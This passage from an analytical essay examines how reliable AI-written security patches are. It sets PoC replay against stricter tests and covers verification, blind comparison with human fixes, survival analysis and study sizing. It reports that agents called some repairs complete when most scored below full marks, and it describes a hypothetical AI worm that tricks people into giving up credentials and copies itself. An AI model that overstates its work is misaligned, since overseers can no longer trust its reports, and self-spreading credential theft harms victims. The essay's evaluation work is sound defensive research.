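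The 25% figure also makes the PoC score look better than it is, because it counts only the failures a defender can see. The known attack still works in those cases, so a sensible defender would send them to a person. The dangerous failures are patches that block the PoC but leave the hole open. If a defender accepts ten patches because they all block the PoC, each has about a 16% chance (155 in 972) of leaving the hole open. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 82%, and the test results would not reveal it.

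These calculations treat the ten flaws as independent, but flaws in the same program are often alike, and an agent that gets one wrong may get the others wrong too. If all ten repairs succeeded or failed together, the most extreme case, the chance of at least one open hole would fall from 87% to 18%, although the average number of open holes would stay the same. The calculations also apply the failure rate from PatchBench, which uses unusually hard flaws. If an agent left ordinary flaws open half as often, the 87% would fall to about 62%.

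The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects the patches before release, and it counts every remaining hole equally. A hole that lets an attacker crash a program briefly is much less serious than one that gives them control of a server.

Finding flaws and installing fixes can matter as much as repair. Suppose defenders find 500 of 1,000 flaws and 70% of users install each fix. If 81.7% of the fixes work, the average user is protected against about 286 of the flaws. Perfect repair would raise that to 350. Raising installation from 70% to 90% with the same imperfect fixes would raise it to 368. A company that improves its model's repair score may therefore help users less than one that makes updates easier to install.

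### What the objections change

People write bad fixes too, so it often makes sense to compare AI fixes with human ones rather than perfect ones. At the failure rate Trail of Bits found for developers' first attempts, ten human fixes have a 74% chance of leaving at least one hole. That makes the 87% for Codex less alarming, especially since PatchBench's flaws were harder than those in an ordinary sample. Where maintainers have no time to write fixes, all ten holes would stay open without AI.

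Attackers also exploit very few flaws, about 1.4% of those recorded, according to VulnCheck. If every flaw were equally likely to be exploited, a system with ten unfixed flaws would have about a 13% chance of containing at least one that attackers exploit. Codex's fixes would reduce that to about 2.5%, whereas the PoC score implies 0.4%. Incomplete fixes would still leave about six times as much risk as the PoC score implies, but much less than 87%.

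The low exploitation rate reduces the benefit of repair as well as the harm from bad fixes. Out of 1,000 flaws, attackers would use about 14. Codex would close about 11 of those, and about two more would look fixed but remain open. Attackers also don't choose flaws at random, and people probably study the fixes for exploited flaws more closely than other fixes. An incomplete fix for a flaw already in use is probably more dangerous than average.

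An incomplete fix may still make an attack harder. It stops criminals who only copy a published exploit and forces others to find another way in. This could be enough to protect a small business that nobody has singled out, but it is weaker protection against someone with an AI agent as cheap and capable as P2Patch's attacker.

Attack scores can be too high as well. BountyBench agents received the report of the flaw before they wrote an exploit. A real target may also have monitoring or other protections that a benchmark lacks, so an exploit that works in a test may fail in practice. Refusals and limits on the number of attempts, however, make the scores too low. Overall, the scores could be too high or too low, and the net error probably differs between benchmarks.

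Repair may also improve quickly. Between DARPA's semifinal in 2024 and its final in 2025, the share of planted flaws that teams patched rose from 25% to 68%, although the rules and the flaws changed. On PatchBench, GPT-5 in OpenHands left 30% of flaws open to at least one of the benchmark's attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol left 18.8%. That is a large improvement for a single flaw, but with ten flaws the chance that at least one stays open falls only from 97% to 88%. To get that chance below 10%, an agent would have to leave about 1% of flaws open.

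As models improve, attackers benefit too. For example, OpenAI's ExploitGym result rose by more than half between two versions of GPT-5.5. Future improvement in repair is a good reason to revisit today's numbers, but it doesn't show that defenders will improve faster than attackers.

### Attacks that do not need a flaw

Saxe (2026) argues in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* that even perfect repair would not end cyberattacks. Many attackers trick people into handing over a password, which works even when the software has no bugs. Saxe gives the hypothetical example of an AI worm that persuades people to give it their login and credit card details, uses them to get more computing power, copies itself and repeats the process.

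This limits what a repair score can show about whether AI favours defenders. Suppose 40% of successful attacks on a group of companies depend on software flaws, and better repair prevents half of those. Successful attacks then fall by 20%, or less if some attackers switch to stealing passwords. The 40% is invented, but whatever the true share is, better repair cannot reduce successful attacks by more than that share.

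Saxe also doubts that anyone could fix every bug. Some bugs are mistakes about who should be allowed to do what. For example, a hospital may intend to show certain records only to doctors who are US citizens, while its software also shows them to nurse practitioners. If nobody has written the rule down, a model can't find it in the code, and someone may first have to decide what the rule should be.

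Saxe considers memory errors easier because a program should never write outside its own memory, whatever its purpose. Saxe expects cheap superintelligence to find and fix such errors with little human help. PatchBench's results show that current models still struggle with many of these supposedly easy flaws, though this doesn't contradict a prediction about superintelligence. The line between easy and hard is also less clear for repair than for discovery. The crash in PHP's `range()` was obviously a bug, but the right fix depended on knowing what the function should accept.

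Mathematical proof has a similar limit. Saxe gives the example of a program that downloads data from trusted websites and is provably secure as long as that data is safe. If an attacker takes over one of those websites, the proof is still correct but no longer applies. Saxe adds that bugs may remain even after a search stops finding them.

Saxe still sees value in repair. Fixing as many bugs as possible makes attacks more expensive, especially when the code is widely used, and Saxe recommends combining repair with other defences according to how much harm each prevents per dollar. This is a reason to use AI for repair even if it never gives defenders an overall advantage.

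### Errors that shrink a conclusion and errors that reverse it

How much an inflated repair score matters depends on what someone concludes from it. The modest claim that AI-written fixes leave defenders better off than no fixes still holds when the inflation is removed. On PatchBench, the number of holes counted as closed falls from 972 to 817 out of 1,000 when the stricter security score replaces the PoC score. Slow installation and the low rate of exploitation reduce the benefit further, but it remains positive.

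For AI repair to favour attackers, the fixes would have to do harm. A published fix could draw attackers to a flaw they hadn't known about. Suppose attackers would have found and exploited 1% of 972 unknown flaws, or about ten. If publishing the fixes reveals all the flaws, and attackers then exploit 10% of the 155 whose fixes are incomplete, they exploit about 16. The fixes would have made things worse even though most of them work. The 1% and 10% rates are invented, and the result depends on publication making a flaw that remains open much more likely to be exploited. It would not apply to a flaw that attackers already use. Patches that break important features could also do more harm than good, particularly if they lead users to stop installing updates.

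Whether AI appears to write more reliable fixes than people depends on which test is used. On the PoC score, Codex leaves 2.8% of flaws open, compared with 12.5% in Trail of Bits' human record. On the stricter score, Codex leaves 18.3% open, which looks worse than the human record. Neither comparison is fair, because the people and the model worked on different flaws.

An error that affects only one side can undermine a claim that AI helps defenders more than attackers. On BountyBench, Codex CLI with o3 patched 36 flaws and exploited 19. If 30% of the patches were wrong, about 25 correct ones would remain, and defence would still be ahead. Defence would also stay ahead if all the patches were correct but reached only 70% of users. If both happened, the equivalent of about 18 flaws would be closed, fewer than the 19 exploited. If a third of those exploits also failed against real defences,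 about 13 would work, and defence would be ahead again.

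## Evidence that would show AI-written fixes hold up

Good evidence that AI-written fixes hold up has to come from tests that bad fixes would fail. Replaying the known attack is a weak test, because the best current models pass it almost every time. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest, with a claim each could refute.

| Evidence | Claim it could refute |
|---|---|
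| Replay of the known attack | The patch stops the attack in the report |
| Held-out attacks and behaviour checks | The patch closes the flaw and leaves the program working |
| Attempt to prove a stated property | No input can violate that property |
| Blind comparison with human fixes, under attack | AI fixes are at least as reliable as human ones |
| Follow-up after release | The fixes hold up in real use |

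### Reporting every outcome

A published repair score should at least tell readers which tests the patches passed and under what conditions. Le and colleagues propose a checklist of five items:

1. The exact prompts, including any instructions specific to one flaw.
2. The agent's tools, and how much of the network it could reach.
3. Where the source code came from, and what the evaluators removed from it, such as later project history.
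4. Which tests decided success: PoC replay, regression tests, maintainers' tests or a combination.
5. An analysis of the failed runs by cause, such as a failed build, a failed test, a timeout or an error in the test setup.

The checklist doesn't require held-out attacks or the number of attempts behind each percentage, and both can change the headline figure. Suppose an agent attempts to fix 200 flaws. The test setup breaks on 12 of them, and the agent stops the known attack on 170 of the remaining 188. Of those 170 patches, 140 also stop the held-out attacks, and 115 of the 140 leave legitimate behaviour intact. Among the 188 attempts with a result, the agent stops the known attack in 90%, stops every attack in 74% and produces a sound fix in 61%. An evaluator who counted only the 140 patches that stopped every attack could advertise a success rate of 82%.

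The 12 broken runs should be reported separately. The rate of sound fixes is 57.5% (115 of 200) if they would all have failed and 63.5% if they would all have succeeded. That range is narrow, but setup failures can be common. In one full run by Le and colleagues, tests that the agent had added clashed with the maintainers' test on about 32% of the bugs. They also found that Claude Code sent every shell command to a second model for a safety check. Their setup couldn't reach that model, so each command waited about two minutes before it ran. The delay hurt most on large projects, where an agent runs the most commands, and made the agent look less able than it was.

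Results on maintainers' tests belong in a separate column from other behaviour checks, because such tests can reject valid fixes, as OpenAI also warns.

### Checking a fix when no reference patch exists

PatchBench compares each patched program with a correct version that Shen and colleagues prepared in advance. A team fixing a new flaw has no correct version, but it does have the vulnerable program, which already handles most inputs properly.

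*Quantitative Symbolic Patch Impact Analysis* (2026) defines an ideal patch as one that changes the program's behaviour on every input that triggers the vulnerability and on no other input. A patch that made the program quit immediately would meet the first condition but not the second.

Sarker and Lahiri (2026), in *DeepDiff*, test the second condition by running the vulnerable and patched programs on inputs that don't crash the vulnerable one and comparing the values that the affected function writes. One of their examples comes from OpenSC, a set of smart card tools, which converted a name into a number and used it as a position in a list without checking that the list was long enough. A wrong patch reversed a condition in the code, so OpenSC rejected every valid name. The patch blocked the PoC and passed the project's tests, none of which checked this behaviour. Running both versions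 on a single valid name exposes the mistake.

To measure how often this works, Sarker and Lahiri planted small errors in developers' fixes and kept the 251 wrong patches that still blocked the PoC. Running the patched programs on harmless inputs and watching for crashes or build failures caught only 6% of them. Comparing behaviour caught 64%, but also flagged 18% of 134 correct patches. Claude Opus 4.6 designed the inputs to reach the changed code. When the researchers made inputs by altering the PoC instead, the comparison caught 10% of the wrong patches.

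If 20 of every 100 patches were wrong, flagging 64% of the wrong patches and 18% of the correct ones would produce about 13 correct alarms and 14 false ones, and miss seven wrong patches. Since about half the alarms would be false, an alarm is a reason for someone to read the patch rather than reject it automatically. Agents' real mistakes may be easier or harder to catch than planted ones.

Some false alarms occur because maintainers meant their fix to do more than stop the crash. In another OpenSC flaw, the old code carried on after a certain error, and the developers' fix also made it stop and report the error. The opposite problem, a missed error, affects the AI patch for PHP's `range()`, which rejects a legitimate call. That call used to crash, so the vulnerable program can't show what the right answer should be.

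For an input that never worked, someone has to decide what the program should do, preferably before seeing the AI patch. They can then write the expected result into a test. The repair system in *EviRepair* (2026) automates a version of this. One agent uses the vulnerability report to build a working attack and a check that describes how the program should behave after the repair. The system does not count agreement among its agents as evidence.

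That rule is sensible because models can be poor at recognising incomplete fixes by reading them. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) tested vulnerability-detection models on flaws that had needed more than one patch. All scored below 50% accuracy, and they often gave the same label to the original, partly fixed and fully fixed code.

### What a proof covers

A formal proof can cover every possible input, not just those selected for a test. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. A program called a verifier then checks mathematically whether the code always meets it.

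Bounded model checking examines every possible run of a program up to a chosen number of steps. It produces either an example that breaks the specification or a proof that holds only up to that number of steps. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) combines this method with AI agents. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes a repair loop built on the same idea, in which a model checker called ESBMC finds a violation, a language model patches the code, and ESBMC checks the patched version.

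Memory errors suit this approach because the rule against them is nearly the same in every program. *KernelArmor* (2026) describes a system that tries to prove memory and thread safety for CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. On 100 kernels from an older benchmark, it verified 89, reported a possible bug in ten and reached no conclusion on one. An earlier tool, ProofWright, verified 74. A team could run the same check after a repair, though neither result is itself a repair score.

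Ordinary software is harder to verify. Hu and colleagues point out that formal analysis needs an accurate model of the program, and that the number of possible states can become too large to search. Compilers are a partial exception because they already had unusually exact specifications of correct output. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) presents a system that repairs compilers and updates their correctness proofs to match, so the repairs are verified.

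For most programs, the main difficulty is deciding what to prove. Suppose a verifier proved that PHP's `range()` never reads a number as text. The AI patch would pass for every possible input, because it throws an error before reading anything that isn't text. But `range(9.9, '0')` would still fail, even though the proof was correct. To rule out this patch, the specification would also have to define which combinations of arguments `range()` accepts.

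*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how well Claude Opus 4.8 writes such specifications, using 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of general Python programming tasks. Without a specification, Claude's patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the tasks. AI auditors then looked for inputs on which Claude's patch and the developers' patch behaved differently. They found such inputs for nearly a third of the passing patches, leaving 58.2% of the tasks with a passing patch and no detected difference. However, a difference from the developers' patch is not always a mistake.

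Claude's success rate rose to about 95% when the researchers gave it a correct specification, but when it had to write its own, it did no better than without one. In a separate test of specification writing, only 56% of Claude's specifications passed an audit, and the most common fault was omitting part of the required behaviour. A verifier that relies on such a specification can accept a patch that gets the omitted behaviour wrong.

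Even with a correct specification, the proof depends on two assumptions. One is that the Python code that runs matches the version the verifier checks, which is written in a language the verifier can handle. The other is that certain facts hold about the existing functions the new code calls. Ma and colleagues test both assumptions extensively but do not prove them.

### Comparing AI and human fixes

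To learn whether AI fixes are as reliable as human ones, researchers need both kinds of fix for the same flaws. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) recommends a direct comparison as future work. A good design would have these steps:

1. Collect new flaws whose details and fixes nobody has published, with the maintainers' agreement.
2. For each flaw, give an AI agent and a human developer the same report, tools and time. State the model, its budget and how well the developer knows the project.
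3. Format both patches alike, and remove names, comments and commit messages that could reveal the author.
4. Ask reviewers who know the project to accept or reject each patch.
5. Give attackers of stated skill each patched program and its patch for a fixed number of hours, and record when they find the first bypass.

A third set of patches, written by AI and corrected by a maintainer, would be closer to what users often receive.

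A study of ordinary software bugs shows why the human patches are essential. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed automatic tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. Without that figure, readers would have blamed the models even for rejections caused by the reviewers' strictness. After adjusting for it, METR still found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

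METR warns that this comparison between people and AI was not fair. Most human developers had improved their patches after feedback, while the models had one attempt. The reviewers may also have recognised some of the merged patches. A test that used new flaws and gave people and AI equal conditions would remove both problems.

Recording the time to first bypass gives more information than recording only whether the attackers succeeded. A patch that resists a skilled attacker for 30 hours protects users better than one that fails in ten minutes, even if both eventually fail. The researchers should also include some fixes with known gaps to measure the attackers' skill.

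*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) meets part of this standard. The researchers tested agents in five private software environments, which included flaws they had reported to the developers but nobody had yet patched. Fixed grading programs, rather than AI judges, scored the work. Codex with GPT-6 Sol averaged about 0.28 out of 1 on repair. Across seven other combinations of agent and model, average repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three, though the two scores measure success differently.

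In repeated sessions with models including GPT-5.6 Sol, they also looked for other working exploits during 524 periods in which the first exploit no longer worked and the code did not change. Another exploit worked in 92 of these periods (18%). Some of the periods fell in the middle of a repair, so 18% is not the failure rate of finished patches.

The attackers also won 115 of the 117 rounds in which a defender had changed the code. But a patch that broke the program counted as a win for the attacker, so this figure doesn't measure how many patches the attackers bypassed. Repairs still needed testing when an agent said they were complete. In a sample of repairs from the private environments, agents described 12 as complete, and nine of those earned less than full marks.

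The study didn't compare the AI with human developers, and five environments are too few to represent software in general. Heldt and colleagues are also withholding the flaws and patches until the software's developers have fixed the flaws, so most outsiders can't yet repeat the work. Any study of unpublished flaws has this problem at first.

### Following fixes after release

After a fix is released, researchers can watch for a second CVE number, a reopened bug report, signs of exploitation or the project undoing the change. Someone has to read each case, because a project may have undone a sound fix for another reason, such as slowing the program down.

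Fixes come out on different dates, so researchers have watched some longer than others. Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for this situation. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) describes earlier research that used it to study how long vulnerabilities last and how long patches take to reach users' computers.

Suppose researchers follow ten AI-written fixes. In month 3 after release, someone finds a gap in one of them. Four others are too recent to reach month 6 before the study ends. Of the five that researchers can still observe in month 6, one turns out to be incomplete.

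| Month after release | Fixes under observation | Found incomplete | Share that passed this point | Share that survived so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 90% × 80% = 72% |

This calculation, called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, puts the failure rate by month 6 at 28%. Dividing two failures by ten fixes gives 20%, which is too low because it treats the four recent fixes as if they had lasted six months. Leaving those four out gives two in six, or 33%, which is too high because it ignores the months they survived. The estimate assumes that the recent fixes would have failed at the same rate as the others, which may be untrue if a newer model wrote them.

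Showing that AI-written fixes hold up will take more than a few months of observation. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* found that developers corrected most of the known incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel within 50 to 200 days, but one error lasted 1,564 days.

Survival here only means that nobody has reported a gap, so researchers have to record how hard people looked for one. For example, attackers might spend ten hours on each of 100 AI fixes and break five, but spend only two hours on each of 100 human fixes and break two. More AI fixes would have failed, but each failure would have taken an average of 200 hours of attack, compared with 100 hours for the human fixes. Useful records would include hours of review, bug bounty payments, the number of users and whether criminals had exploited the original flaw. A stronger design would also take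 a random sample of AI and human fixes and assign each fix the same number of attack hours.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) is the nearest existing study, but it covers code in general. It followed 648,959 lines that AI agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects. When each pull request had equal weight, other developers later changed the agents' lines at a rate about 17% lower than the rate for human lines. The difference was not statistically significant when each line had equal weight instead. Neither result shows whether the code was sound, because developers also change good code, and a security gap can remain in lines that nobody touches.

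Rahman and colleagues also checked who wrote the code in 325 pull requests attributed to agents. Agents made all the substantive changes in 67%, an agent and a person both contributed in 22%, and a person made all the changes in 6%. The authorship of the rest was unclear. *X.js* (2026), which examined patches for flaws in Node.js packages, could identify AI involvement only where developers had disclosed it. Researchers who want to follow AI-written fixes should therefore record who or what wrote each patch when it is submitted, because they may not be able to tell later.

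### How many fixes a study needs

The calculations in this part are the author's own and use standard formulas. Suppose attackers test *n* fixes and break none. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, called the 95% upper bound, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

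```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,  which gives  p ≈ 3/n
```

A set of 100 clean results still allows a failure rate as high as 3%, and it takes about 300 to rule out a rate above 1%. These figures assume that attackers find every gap. If they find only half, the bound doubles, to about 6% for 100 clean results.

A comparison between AI and human fixes needs more data. Suppose one group fails 7% of the time and the other 14%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's power) and accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists. These choices give the values 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula for the size of each group:

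```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.07 × 0.93 + 0.14 × 0.86) / (0.14 − 0.07)²
  = 7.84 × 0.1855 / 0.0049
  ≈ 297
```

The study therefore needs about 300 fixes in each group. To detect a smaller difference, such as that between 12.5% (Trail of Bits' figure for human first attempts) and 18.3% (the share of flaws that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol left open on PatchBench), it would need about 600 per group. Weak attackers also raise the number. If they find only half of the gaps, the measured failure rates will be 3.5% and 7%, and the study will need about 630 fixes per group instead of 300.

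Testing AI and human fixes on the same flaws can reduce the number of flaws needed, because some flaws are hard for everyone. If the AI and human fixes both fail on the same 4% of flaws, about 210 flaws are enough to distinguish a 7% failure rate from a 14% one.

A study also needs more flaws when several come from the same project, because an agent that misunderstands a project may get more than one of its flaws wrong. Heldt and colleagues measured this effect on 209 public flaws from 46 repositories. The repair rate of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 was 22.5 percentage points lower than its exploit rate. The uncertainty range for that gap was about 14 to 31 points when they treated each flaw as independent, and 7 to 38 points when they allowed for shared repositories. Because the second range is almost twice as wide, the study would need more than three times as many flaws for the same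 precision. For the two other systems they tested, it would need about 40% to 60% more. A study planned with 300 independent flaws per group might therefore need 430 to 1,000, unless it takes only one or two from each project.

### Costs, and when to act sooner

A comparison of this size would be expensive. If human attackers spent one eight-hour day on each of 600 patches, the attacks alone would take 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. Developers would also have to write 300 fixes, and maintainers to review all 600 patches.

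AI agents can do some of this work. In P2Patch, Iranmanesh and colleagues used them both to write patches and to attack them. Human attackers could then concentrate on a random sample of the patches that survived. In *SecProbe* (2026), two AI judges rated 353 patches from 0 to 100, and a security expert reviewed only the 41 whose ratings differed by more than 20 points, judging 29 of them incomplete. This saves most of the expert's time, but both judges can rate a bad patch highly, so the expert should also review a random sample of the patches they agree on.

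If follow-up takes a long time, companies may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. The results would still be useful for judging a practice, such as requiring a second attack before every release, but they would be a less reliable guide to the newest model.

Individual defenders sometimes can't wait even a week for better tests. As an invented example, suppose attackers are already exploiting a flaw, and an unpatched system has a 2% chance of a break-in each day. Over seven days, the risk is about 13%. If a patch that stops only the known attack halves the daily risk, the seven-day risk falls to about 7%. Installing an imperfect patch early is often reasonable when the attack is under way and administrators can easily undo the change. The case for installing it early is weaker if the patch might stop a hospital system from working, or if administrators can switch off the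 vulnerable feature for a few days.

The team that releases such a patch should tell users it is provisional and keep the original report open. Attackers can read the patch as soon as it is public, so the team should start looking for a bypass the same day.
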